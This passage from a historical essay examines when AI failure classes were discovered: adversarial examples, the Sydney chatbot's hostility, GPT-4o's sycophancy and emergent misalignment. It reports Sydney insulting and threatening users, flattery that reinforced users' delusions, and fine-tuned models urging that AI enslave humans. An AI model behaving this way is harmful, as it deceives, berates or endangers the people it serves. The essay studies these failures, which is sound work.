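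Under this definition, a spam email padded with innocent words is an adversarial example. The man who coined the term therefore prefers a definition under which his own paper came about nine years after the first. Biggio and Roli also reject the requirement that the change be small. Their technical reason is sound, because judging a system's security requires knowing the worst an attacker can do within some limit, and the smallest change that causes an error does not show this. Their preferred definition also strengthens their claim to priority.

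If the class is any deliberate evasion of a learned classifier, the earliest of these papers is from 2004, and the practice is older. If the class is gradient-based evasion of a nonlinear classifier, the date is 2013 and the credit goes to Biggio's group. The group said that a technique Golland published in 2002 inspired its method, but publishing a technique is not the same as reporting a failure. If the class is an imperceptible change to an image given to a deep network, the date is December 2013 and the credit goes to Szegedy's group.

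The two finds of 2013 are so close together that their order depends on the dating rule. Biggio and Roli's timeline of the field uses the date of peer-reviewed publication. It therefore places Szegedy's paper, presented at a conference in Banff in April 2014, in the year after Biggio's.

| Dating rule | Biggio's group | Szegedy's group | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest private record | None known; the idea dates from around February 2013 | 2012, in an email that Goodfellow mentions | Szegedy's, provisionally |
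| First public text | 2013, before Szegedy's paper | 21 December 2013 | Biggio's |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 2013 | April 2014 | Biggio's |
| Date on the preprint server | August 2017 | 21 December 2013 | Szegedy's |

The paper in the last row is easy to misdate. Biggio's group didn't put it on the preprint server until four years after publication, so a search there gives a date four years too late. Finding the right year requires checking the original conference volume or later reference lists, such as the one in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017). Preprint dates work well for deep learning, where researchers usually post early, but they disadvantage researchers from fields where early posting is less common.

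For most purposes, the date of the first public text is the fairest of the four, because that is when other people could first learn of the failure. The private record would be a better guide to who understood it first, but the evidence for it is one unpublished email.

### When older work counts as a discovery

Biggio and Roli call the spam emails of 2004 "the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers for spam filtering". Nobody used the term that way in 2004, so this may be hindsight relabelling. Applying the later term is harmless, though, if the finding was the same.

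A workable criterion is whether the earlier authors made the general claim at the time, with some evidence, that systems of some kind are open to this failure. The claim also has to include whatever distinguishes the class from broader ones. If they only reported an instance, calling them the discoverers of the class relabels their work in hindsight.

Dalvi and colleagues meet this criterion for the broad class. They wrote that adversaries manipulate data to defeat classifiers in domains including spam, intrusion detection, fraud detection, surveillance and counter-terrorism, and they supported the claim with experiments on spam. It is fair to say that they described the evasion of learned classifiers in 2004. It is misleading to say without qualification that adversarial examples date from 2004, because many readers will think of invisible changes to pictures, and Dalvi's group made no claim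 about those.

The spammers don't qualify on the surviving evidence, though some of them may have understood why their tricks worked. The criterion is biased towards people who write papers, which can be corrected only if someone finds an old forum post or a spammer's manual. Matsumoto's group, as Biggio and Roli describe its work, showed a weakness in fingerprint recognition, not in learned classifiers generally, so including it means relabelling earlier work.

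The criterion gives the right answer for Šrndić and Laskov, while a search for matching behaviour would not. Their results include malicious files that evaded a nonlinear detector after the attack, so by behaviour alone they have an instance from February 2013. But their general claim was that such detectors resist evasion.

Biggio's group is the hardest to place. Its 2013 paper stated that its method applies to any classifier with a differentiable discriminant function, which roughly means any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. That includes deep networks, so the group had published a general claim that covered them before Szegedy's paper appeared, with evidence from small networks that had a single hidden layer. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), which cites a survey by Biggio for the early history,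 aptly says that this work "anticipated the discovery" of adversarial examples against deep networks.

But the group had not claimed that the changes could be invisible, which was what surprised people. Goodfellow suggests that the surprise came when it did because, until about 2013, models made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that few researchers were interested in deliberately caused ones. Once networks recognised objects about as well as people did on standard tests, an error caused by an invisible change was plainly a different kind of failure from a spam filter missing a disguised advertisement. For that narrower class, Szegedy's group has the earliest known claim, and none of the older papers that Biggio and Roli cite undermines it.

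## Microsoft's Sydney chatbot: a user report that went unnoticed

The earliest known report of hostile behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot was a complaint on a customer support forum, and hardly anyone outside the forum seems to have noticed it for about three months. Biggio's and Szegedy's groups, by contrast, published at conferences, where other researchers would look.

Microsoft presented the chatbot, a language model from OpenAI attached to the Bing search engine, on 7 February 2023. Nearly 100 journalists and analysts attended the event at its Redmond headquarters, as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered search*. People on a waiting list began getting access the following week, and some soon posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted them.

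Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, described a conversation that appeared on Twitter on 13 February. A user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet and that the year was 2022. When the user objected that it was 2023, the chatbot suggested that the user's phone was faulty, then complained that the user was wasting its time and told them to apologise. Willison (2023) collected such conversations in *Bing*. He took the title from a reply in which the chatbot promised not to harm the user unless the user harmed it first.

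On the evening of 14 February, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. According to Fortune (2023), it told him it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations.

The failure class is hostility towards users, in which a chatbot insults, threatens or berates them, often after they contradict it. Roose's conversation was the most famous of the month, but it fits this definition badly because most of what alarmed him was not hostile.

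### The complaint of 23 November

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone using the name Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled "This AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". Gupta had used the chatbot in a test that Microsoft was running in India. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that, according to Gupta, the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that no one would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed. You are wasting your time and energy."

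Other users added their own experiences. *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai) describes an exchange dated 5 December, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter in October. The chatbot maintained that Parag Agrawal was still Twitter's chief executive and accused the user who corrected it of spreading disinformation. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes another user who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative answered that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing.

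The thread drew wider attention on 20 February 2023, 89 days after Gupta started it, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted about it on Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. Willison linked to it on his blog the same day. On 21 February a Twitter user passed on Schmidt's find, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus received a tip. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus recalled that he first suspected a hoax, then traced it through Mastodon to the original page on Microsoft's site.

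Press coverage began within days and introduced some errors. Al-Sibai credited Marcus with pointing out the thread and did not mention Schmidt. The tweet of 21 February dated the Indian test to "4 months ago", and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* repeated the figure in its headline. Gupta's post was just under three months old.

### What the post proves

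The post's date is fairly reliable. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago*, the page's edit history showed that nobody had revised the question or the replies since they were posted. The date stamp came from Microsoft's own forum, and Microsoft had no reason to make an embarrassing complaint look older than it was. The dates on Preamble's emails about prompt injection are less reliable, because Preamble published the emails itself and benefits from an early date.

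The content is harder to check. Mollman wrote that Fortune could not independently confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, and Al-Sibai gave the same warning about the thread as a whole. Even so, the replies are very probably genuine. A hoaxer writing in November would have had to invent the style of abuse that strangers in other countries received from Bing in February. The exchange of 5 December also follows the same pattern as the one about the *Avatar* film: the chatbot states an outdated fact, the user corrects it, and the chatbot becomes hostile.

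The observation date is therefore 23 November 2022 at the latest, and a user found the failure. Gupta's report in the thread described one bad conversation, but by 5 December the thread had become a public report of a recurring failure in one system. Several people had complained by then, and at least one had concluded that the fault lay in the bot, not in a single answer. Nobody is known to have suggested in the thread that other chatbots would behave the same way.

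Several journalists went further and concluded that Microsoft had known about the bot's flaws. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* inferred this from the tests in India and Indonesia. Digital Trends thought Gupta's attempt to give feedback and report the chatbot made the claim somewhat more credible. But in the exchange that Mollman quotes, Gupta was threatening the chatbot with a report, and a threat made to a chatbot may never reach a person.

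The thread establishes that Microsoft had the report on its own site. The service representative is the only person on the company's side known to have read it at the time, and she could not tell which product it concerned.

Some evidence suggests that at least one senior manager did not know. On 19 February, the day before Schmidt's post, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Microsoft had run Sydney in several markets for a year and received "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reported that Parakhin later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints. Parakhin had an obvious interest in the denial, but he would have been foolish to make it if he had known that anyone could refute it from his own company's website. His tweet is decent evidence of what he knew, but much weaker evidence of what the engineers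 who ran the test knew.

Microsoft may also have learned of the problem privately, from OpenAI. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. If so, Microsoft would have known even if nobody read the forum.

### Whether it was the same system

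After the thread surfaced, Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. This suggests that Gupta had been talking to a predecessor of the February chatbot. If so, the complaint was about a different model's failure.

However, the statement only dates the start of the tests and does not identify the model that Indian users were talking to on 23 November 2022, about two years later. The version that Microsoft gave to Digital Trends and Al-Sibai changes the starting date to "more than a year ago". MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) cites The Verge for public tests from 2021 in a few countries. A feature that ran for that long could easily have changed models while keeping its code name.

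Later evidence suggests that it did. GeekWire reported that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running an early version of it for five weeks. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Courthouse News, she said that test versions of ChatGPT had been released in India through Microsoft without initial safety or board approval.

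Gupta was therefore probably talking to an early GPT-4, since the country, the year and the behaviour all fit. But no public record ties Gupta's conversation to the GPT-4 test, and Microsoft could have been running an older model for some users at the same time. The exchange about Twitter is weak evidence for a newer model. Agrawal became chief executive in November 2021, so a model from 2020 could not have learned this in training, but the chatbot might have found his name through a web search.

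If the model was an early GPT-4, Gupta found the failure in a version of the February product before its launch, which makes the discovery lag negative. If it was an older model, the thread still contains early instances of the failure class, but it would be a weaker warning about the product Microsoft launched, and users in February would have the better claim to finding the failure there. Even if the underlying model was the same, Microsoft may have changed the instructions or training between November and February. A company record of which model answered Indian users on 23 November would resolve most of this uncertainty.

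A broader definition would make the question of models irrelevant. Matsakis argued that Microsoft's executives should have known that chatbots tend to go wrong when users provoke them. She cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. If the class is "chatbots that produce offensive text", its first instance dates from 2016 or earlier. But Tay was repeating the kind of abuse that users had fed it. Calling it an early Sydney would be relabelling it in hindsight, because Sydney in 2022 attacked the person using it, sometimes just for correcting it.

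### Public for 89 days

The thread was public from 23 November, but few people had a reason to look for it. Microsoft had not publicised the test, so outsiders didn't know that Bing had a chatbot and didn't recognise the name Sydney in the thread's title. The name spread with the screenshots in mid-February, about a week before Schmidt's post.

The thread became known because the failure was already famous. If Microsoft had corrected the behaviour before the launch, the same complaints would have been just as public, but probably nobody would have looked for them. Old warnings look more telling than they were because people search for them after a scandal, while nobody counts the similar complaints about products that never caused one. A support forum collects many angry posts, and in November little set this one apart except the strangeness of the replies it quoted.

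The more realistic date for judging a regulator here is 20 February, when someone with an audience noticed the thread. The public report date is usually the right one, but no regulator could reasonably have been expected to find a complaint about an unannounced product on a support forum. A record of a failure should therefore list the date it was noticed separately from the public report date whenever the two are far apart. Branch and colleagues' paper on GPT-3 had a similar gap of about a week, which ended when Willison linked to it.

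Unlike a regulator, Microsoft ran both the test and the forum, so it could have had someone collect complaints about the chatbot. November is therefore a fair date for judging how well it listened to its users, even if nobody on the Bing team saw the thread. After Roose's conversation, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right about the lab, but a limited test with ordinary users had probably already produced the discovery, which weakens the case that a launch as large as February's was needed.

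### A page that is no longer there

In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) added a note to his link on 14 July 2025 saying that Microsoft's forum was no longer online but an archived copy of the thread remained. One such copy dates from 29 March 2023, more than a month after the story spread.

An archived copy shows what the page contained on the day it was copied, including the date that Microsoft's forum displayed, but it cannot independently confirm that date. Schmidt's and Willison's posts prove that the thread existed by 20 February, but by then anyone could have imitated the chatbot's style from the news. The claim that Gupta's complaint came first therefore depends on the forum's date stamp and on the edit history that Digital Trends inspected while the page was still up. Outsiders can no longer inspect that history on the live page, and the articles are not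 a full substitute, partly because some describe Gupta as a man and others as a woman.

Older evidence may have disappeared with the forum. A reader commenting on Marcus's newsletter linked to another thread on the forum, from 2021, in which someone was already discussing a Bing chatbot named Sydney. The reader described the thread in one sentence and did not mention whether the chatbot had been rude to anyone. If it had, the first observation of this failure class would move back by about a year or more, though almost certainly for an earlier model. Only Microsoft could check this unless a copy of the thread survives.

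## Sycophancy: published research, internal warnings and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a mistaken belief, withdraw a correct answer because the user objects, or praise a hopeless business plan. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too heavily.

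The complaints about Sydney had been on a public forum all along, but most of the evidence about GPT-4o was inside OpenAI and came out in stages over the following months. Researchers had publicly predicted, named and measured sycophancy itself years earlier.

### From a prediction to measurements

In the blog post *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (21 September 2021), Cotra imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The applicants include saints, who want to help, sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and schemers, who have their own plans.

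The child stands for the people who train an AI model, and the applicants stand for the models that training might produce. Trainers reward a model when they approve of its work, but they will sometimes approve of bad work that looks good. Cotra argued that this could produce models that "single-mindedly pursue human approval". One of her examples was a financial adviser that puts clients into Ponzi schemes because their apparent returns are high.

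In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published measurements of sycophancy, using test questions written by a language model. In these tests, an imaginary user stated a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and the model being tested then answered a multiple-choice question. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often.

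These tests were artificial, and it was unclear whether commercial chatbots behaved the same way in ordinary use. In October 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al.) examined five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one task, the researchers expressed doubt about a chatbot's answer and asked whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another task, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%. Meta's Llama 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was least affected.

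The assistants also gave more positive comments on a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it. In the fourth task, the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause that Cotra had proposed. Developers train such assistants partly with a preference model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and scores new ones. In 15,000 of these pairs, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people had chosen. The preference model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower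 45% of the time.

### Whether a prediction counts as a discovery

Cotra has a serious claim to priority because she described the class and proposed a cause for it, and Sharma and colleagues credit her and Perez's group for their use of the word "sycophancy". But her post reported no instance of it. She cited early signs that models sometimes pursue goals their designers did not intend, but none involved a chatbot seeking approval. Her argument also allowed for training to produce "saints" instead of sycophants, so finding no sycophancy in the first tests would not have refuted it.

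The spam researchers of 2004 counted as discoverers of evasion because they made a general claim and supported it with evidence. Cotra predicted sycophancy in September 2021, but by that criterion Perez's group discovered it, no later than December 2022. Counting predictions as discoveries would give people credit for every failure they imagined, and nobody records the imagined failures that never appeared.

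There is also some doubt about whether Perez's group found what Cotra had predicted. The models she described want approval and may falsify evidence to get it, whereas a model can repeat a user's opinion without wanting anything. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Every base model, which has only learned to continue text, already deferred to a claim in its prompt. The base models largely did not give up a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did.

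Training on human approval could explain the second behaviour but not the first. The 2022 tests, in which the user stated a view at the outset, look more like the first behaviour. So if the definition of sycophancy includes Cotra's cause, the "are you sure?" task of October 2023, ten months later, is the better candidate for its earliest measurement.

Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of sycophancy someone has found. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations. A program that read only the responses could tell the kinds apart with only 57.8% accuracy, although they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. The broad definition of sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, is easier to apply and covers GPT-4o's behaviour after the April 2025 update.

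### The update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. One mocked the model's flattery by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

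In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention any doubts among the staff. It published a second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025) had criticised the first as "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second.

According to this second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

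Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks and gave the new version to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI's experts also tried the model by hand, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy at this stage, as some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company released the update because it gave more weight to the good test results and user feedback than to a few experts' impressions.

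Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which gives a different account of the testing. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem of sycophancy.

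The article says the channel existed before the decision to release the update but doesn't say when it was created. If it existed by 23 April, OpenAI's staff had recognised the failure by name before the public saw the update. The company's statement could still be literally true if nobody had used that name in the formal test results. The date of the channel's first message would show whether it existed by then, and OpenAI presumably has that date.

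### Three discoveries in one episode

The claim that OpenAI "knew about sycophancy" can mean that it knew about sycophancy as a failure class, about its presence in GPT-4o, or about its effect on vulnerable people. Different people discovered these at different times.

| What someone found | Date | Finder | What could change the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models can be sycophantic | By December 2022 | Perez's group at Anthropic | An older test, or a definition that includes the cause |
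| GPT-4o is sycophantic | In private, before 24 April 2025; in public, 25–27 April | OpenAI's testers; users | Internal messages, or complaints about earlier versions |
| Its sycophancy harms vulnerable people | Between March and July 2025 | Users and their families, then journalists | Chat logs, or medical research |

The second row concerns the April update, which staff called HH. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI replaced HH with GG, an earlier version from late March 2025. OpenAI first described GG as more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The failure had therefore been in the public product for about a month before HH made it obvious.

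The date of the third discovery is the hardest to establish. In March 2025 Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that the emails put a new kind of behaviour "on our radar". The senders were delighted and saw nothing wrong. The executives noticed something odd, which makes March an observation date, but there is no sign that they yet understood it as harm caused by flattery.

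Within days of the rollback, a Reddit thread and a magazine article described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Hill had written about further cases by 30 July, when Georgetown Law published a *Tech Brief* (2025) prompted by her article. In August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), people were posting such stories under the name "AI psychosis", and mental health experts thought the anecdotes deserved study.

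By November the *Times* had found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had gone to hospital and three had died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, since some people are prone to delusions without a chatbot.

Some former staff would date the discovery of harm much earlier. In 2020 many users of Replika, an AI companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, were becoming dependent on it. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

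Krueger's tests are good evidence that OpenAI had been warned about emotional dependence and dangerous advice. But the tests involved a much older model, and dangerous advice is a different failure from flattery. Dating the discovery of GPT-4o's harms to 2020 would be relabelling the earlier findings in hindsight.

### How the private knowledge came out

The testers' unease became public on 2 May, at least eight days after they felt it. The March emails and the Slack channel became public in November, and the internal debate about Replika did so about five years after it took place. The sources of these disclosures all had a stake in the dates.

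OpenAI looks better if its tests had a gap than if it ignored a warning. Its admission that testers had doubts is therefore believable, because it goes against the company's interest. But OpenAI benefits from saying that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, so that statement needs outside support, which the *Times* article does not provide.

The employees who spoke to the *Times* may have had the opposite motive, because anyone who objected to HH looks wise in hindsight. Some insisted on anonymity for fear of losing their jobs, so readers can't judge how close they were to the decision. The *Times* is also in a legal fight with OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the newspaper and other publishers accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT logs. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries also quoted executives by name, and OpenAI had already confirmed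 the central point about the testers.

Later articles can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, on the retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, repeats the *Times*'s account of the internal warning. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had said in internal meetings that the model's harms were hard to contain. Without dates for those meetings, the report doesn't show that OpenAI knew of the problem any earlier.

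An early discovery date helps people suing OpenAI, because a company that knew of a danger has less excuse for not warning about it. Fortune (2025) reported on seven lawsuits claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If proven, this would move the date by which OpenAI knew of the problem back about eleven months, to May 2024 or earlier.

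Some of the 2026 filings rely on what OpenAI had already published. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's April 2025 statement when discussing GPT-4o's flattery. Florida's June 2026 complaint quotes it too, according to PPC Land. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that Florida also alleges OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week and Altman overruled safety staff who wanted longer. If that is true, it shows recklessness, but a shorter test would also have given the staff less chance to notice sycophancy.

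A January 2026 lawsuit could move the occurrence date earlier. John Jacquez, who has schizoaffective disorder, alleges that in September 2024 ChatGPT enthusiastically endorsed a theory of "mathematical cosmology" he believed he had discovered. Soha's *Người đàn ông kiện OpenAI vì ảo giác từ ChatGPT* reports that his family had told him the theory made no sense. Authentic logs would establish an instance seven months before HH, but Jacquez would still not count as an early finder, because by his own account he did not realise what had happened until August 2025.

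Lawsuits and state subpoenas may bring out more internal records. National Law Review reports in *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) that a California court has coordinated twelve suits over ChatGPT, and it expects the plaintiffs to demand OpenAI's safety evaluations and testers' records. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that a coalition of states has demanded records about sycophancy. Eight states sued on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable design reinforces dangerous beliefs. Geo News notes in *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) that no court has established these claims.

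Litigation has already exposed other private warnings at OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) described newly unsealed evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft employees had privately warned that their products could replace journalism.

### Whether the laboratory knew first

Anthropic found sycophancy as a class of failure early and published its results. OpenAI's first known evidence of the harm from GPT-4o came from its users. The argument that OpenAI knew first is strongest for HH, but even there it depends on what the testers understood.

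A tester who says that a model feels off has observed a problem, but recognising it as sycophancy means seeing that the model is pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good sense. A complaint about tone and style could equally concern a chatbot that had become curt or used too many exclamation marks. OpenAI's account therefore supports an observation date before 24 April for the testers, but no recognition date. The three employees who described the Slack channel also provide evidence of recognition, though only from memory and without giving a day.

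Hindsight also makes the testers' remarks seem more important, as it did with the forum thread about Sydney. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o by then, but has not published how often testers found the others slightly off. Without that record, it is unclear whether the remark about HH was a new and serious warning or one that testers made about most updates, in which case it carried little information.

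A good reply to these doubts is that staff have reasons not to write down what they recognise. A message calling a product dangerous can damage a career, and in a lawsuit it becomes evidence against the employer. An employee may write "slightly off" and say something much blunter over lunch. The files would then show only that the employee had noticed something odd, even if they had understood the problem, and anyone relying on those files would date the laboratory's knowledge too late. A lack of written warnings is therefore weak evidence that nobody understood the problem.

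Nobody knows how large either bias is, so they may not cancel out. Staff have probably become more reluctant to write things down since August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life, sued OpenAI. The April 2025 messages may be franker than anything staff have written about later models.

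## Emergent misalignment: measuring surprise before publication

Emergent misalignment is a failure in which a language model, after further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in a preprint in February 2025. Before releasing the preprint, they asked other researchers how surprising they would find such results. None of the discoverers in the earlier cases seems to have done this. The answers help in judging later claims that everyone already knew about the failure.

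### The insecure-code experiment

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on new data. The data consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to someone who was fed up with her husband.

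The *Nature* version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, January 2026), put the rate of such answers at 20% on eight selected questions, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers, and the team checked that its ratings broadly matched their own. These figures don't show how often a user would meet the failure in ordinary conversation. A referee for *Nature* noted rates of around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o on a second set of questions, which the team had fixed in advance.

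The controls are more informative than the rates. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The team inferred that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, not just the code. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences produced by another copy that had been told to be evil. The sequences included many numbers like 666. That model gave misaligned answers too, mostly when the questions resembled its training data.

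*On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post about the preprint, reproduces a comment in which Betley described how the team found emergent misalignment. The insecure-code models came from an earlier project, which tested whether models can report behaviour they have learned. When the researchers asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves much lower than usual, so the researchers checked whether they really were misaligned. The researchers therefore observed the low ratings first and recognised the misalignment when they checked. Betley gave no date for either step. *Nature* credits him and Anna Sztyber-Betley with the initial finding.

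The public report, the paper and the name all date from February 2025, which makes this class much easier to date than prompt injection. Relying on the *Nature* article would give a date eleven months too late, although its abstract mentions the earlier work. The first occurrence may be older. The programming requests came from a 2024 study of models with hidden triggers, and anyone who had trained a model on insecure code by then may have had an instance and missed it because they never asked the model about anything else.

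### Remembering what one expected

After the preprint appeared, some people on Twitter replied that the result was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* suggests that most of them were misdescribing what they had believed before. Experiments on hindsight bias give grounds for this suspicion. They show that people who know an outcome tend to overstate how foreseeable it was.

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 article that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, with a different outcome for each group. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

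Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across six versions of this experiment. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who had read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% and a Gurka victory 21.3%. Students who had read that the British won gave a British victory 57.2%, and those who had read that the Gurkas won gave a Gurka victory 38.4%.

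Telling students to disregard the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, with 94 students, some had to guess the answers of others who did not know the outcome, and the average difference was 8.7 points. He also described a study in which people estimated the chances of events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

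The exact numbers may not apply to AI researchers, who judge their own field rather than an obscure colonial war. The replication record is also mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Even if the average bias is small, someone's memory of having expected a result is poor evidence for an early recognition date because outsiders cannot check it.

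Fischhoff also measured an effect that matters at least as much for discovery dates. He asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the description was. One fact was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on average, against 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkas had won. A reader of old AI papers who already knows about a failure can make the same mistake. A sentence that was one of thousands in 2023 then looks like the first description of that failure, and the reader dates the discovery earlier although nobody has found a new document.

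*Nature*'s *Peer Review File* contains a possible example of hindsight bias. In the first round, one referee wrote that the team's observation seemed novel and asked how it related to recent work on refusals by Arditi and colleagues, who had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. In the second round, the same referee argued that Arditi's result made the new one unsurprising. This is not a clean test of hindsight bias, because the referee knew the outcome both times, and further thought could also explain the change. Another referee found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising.

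### The survey before release

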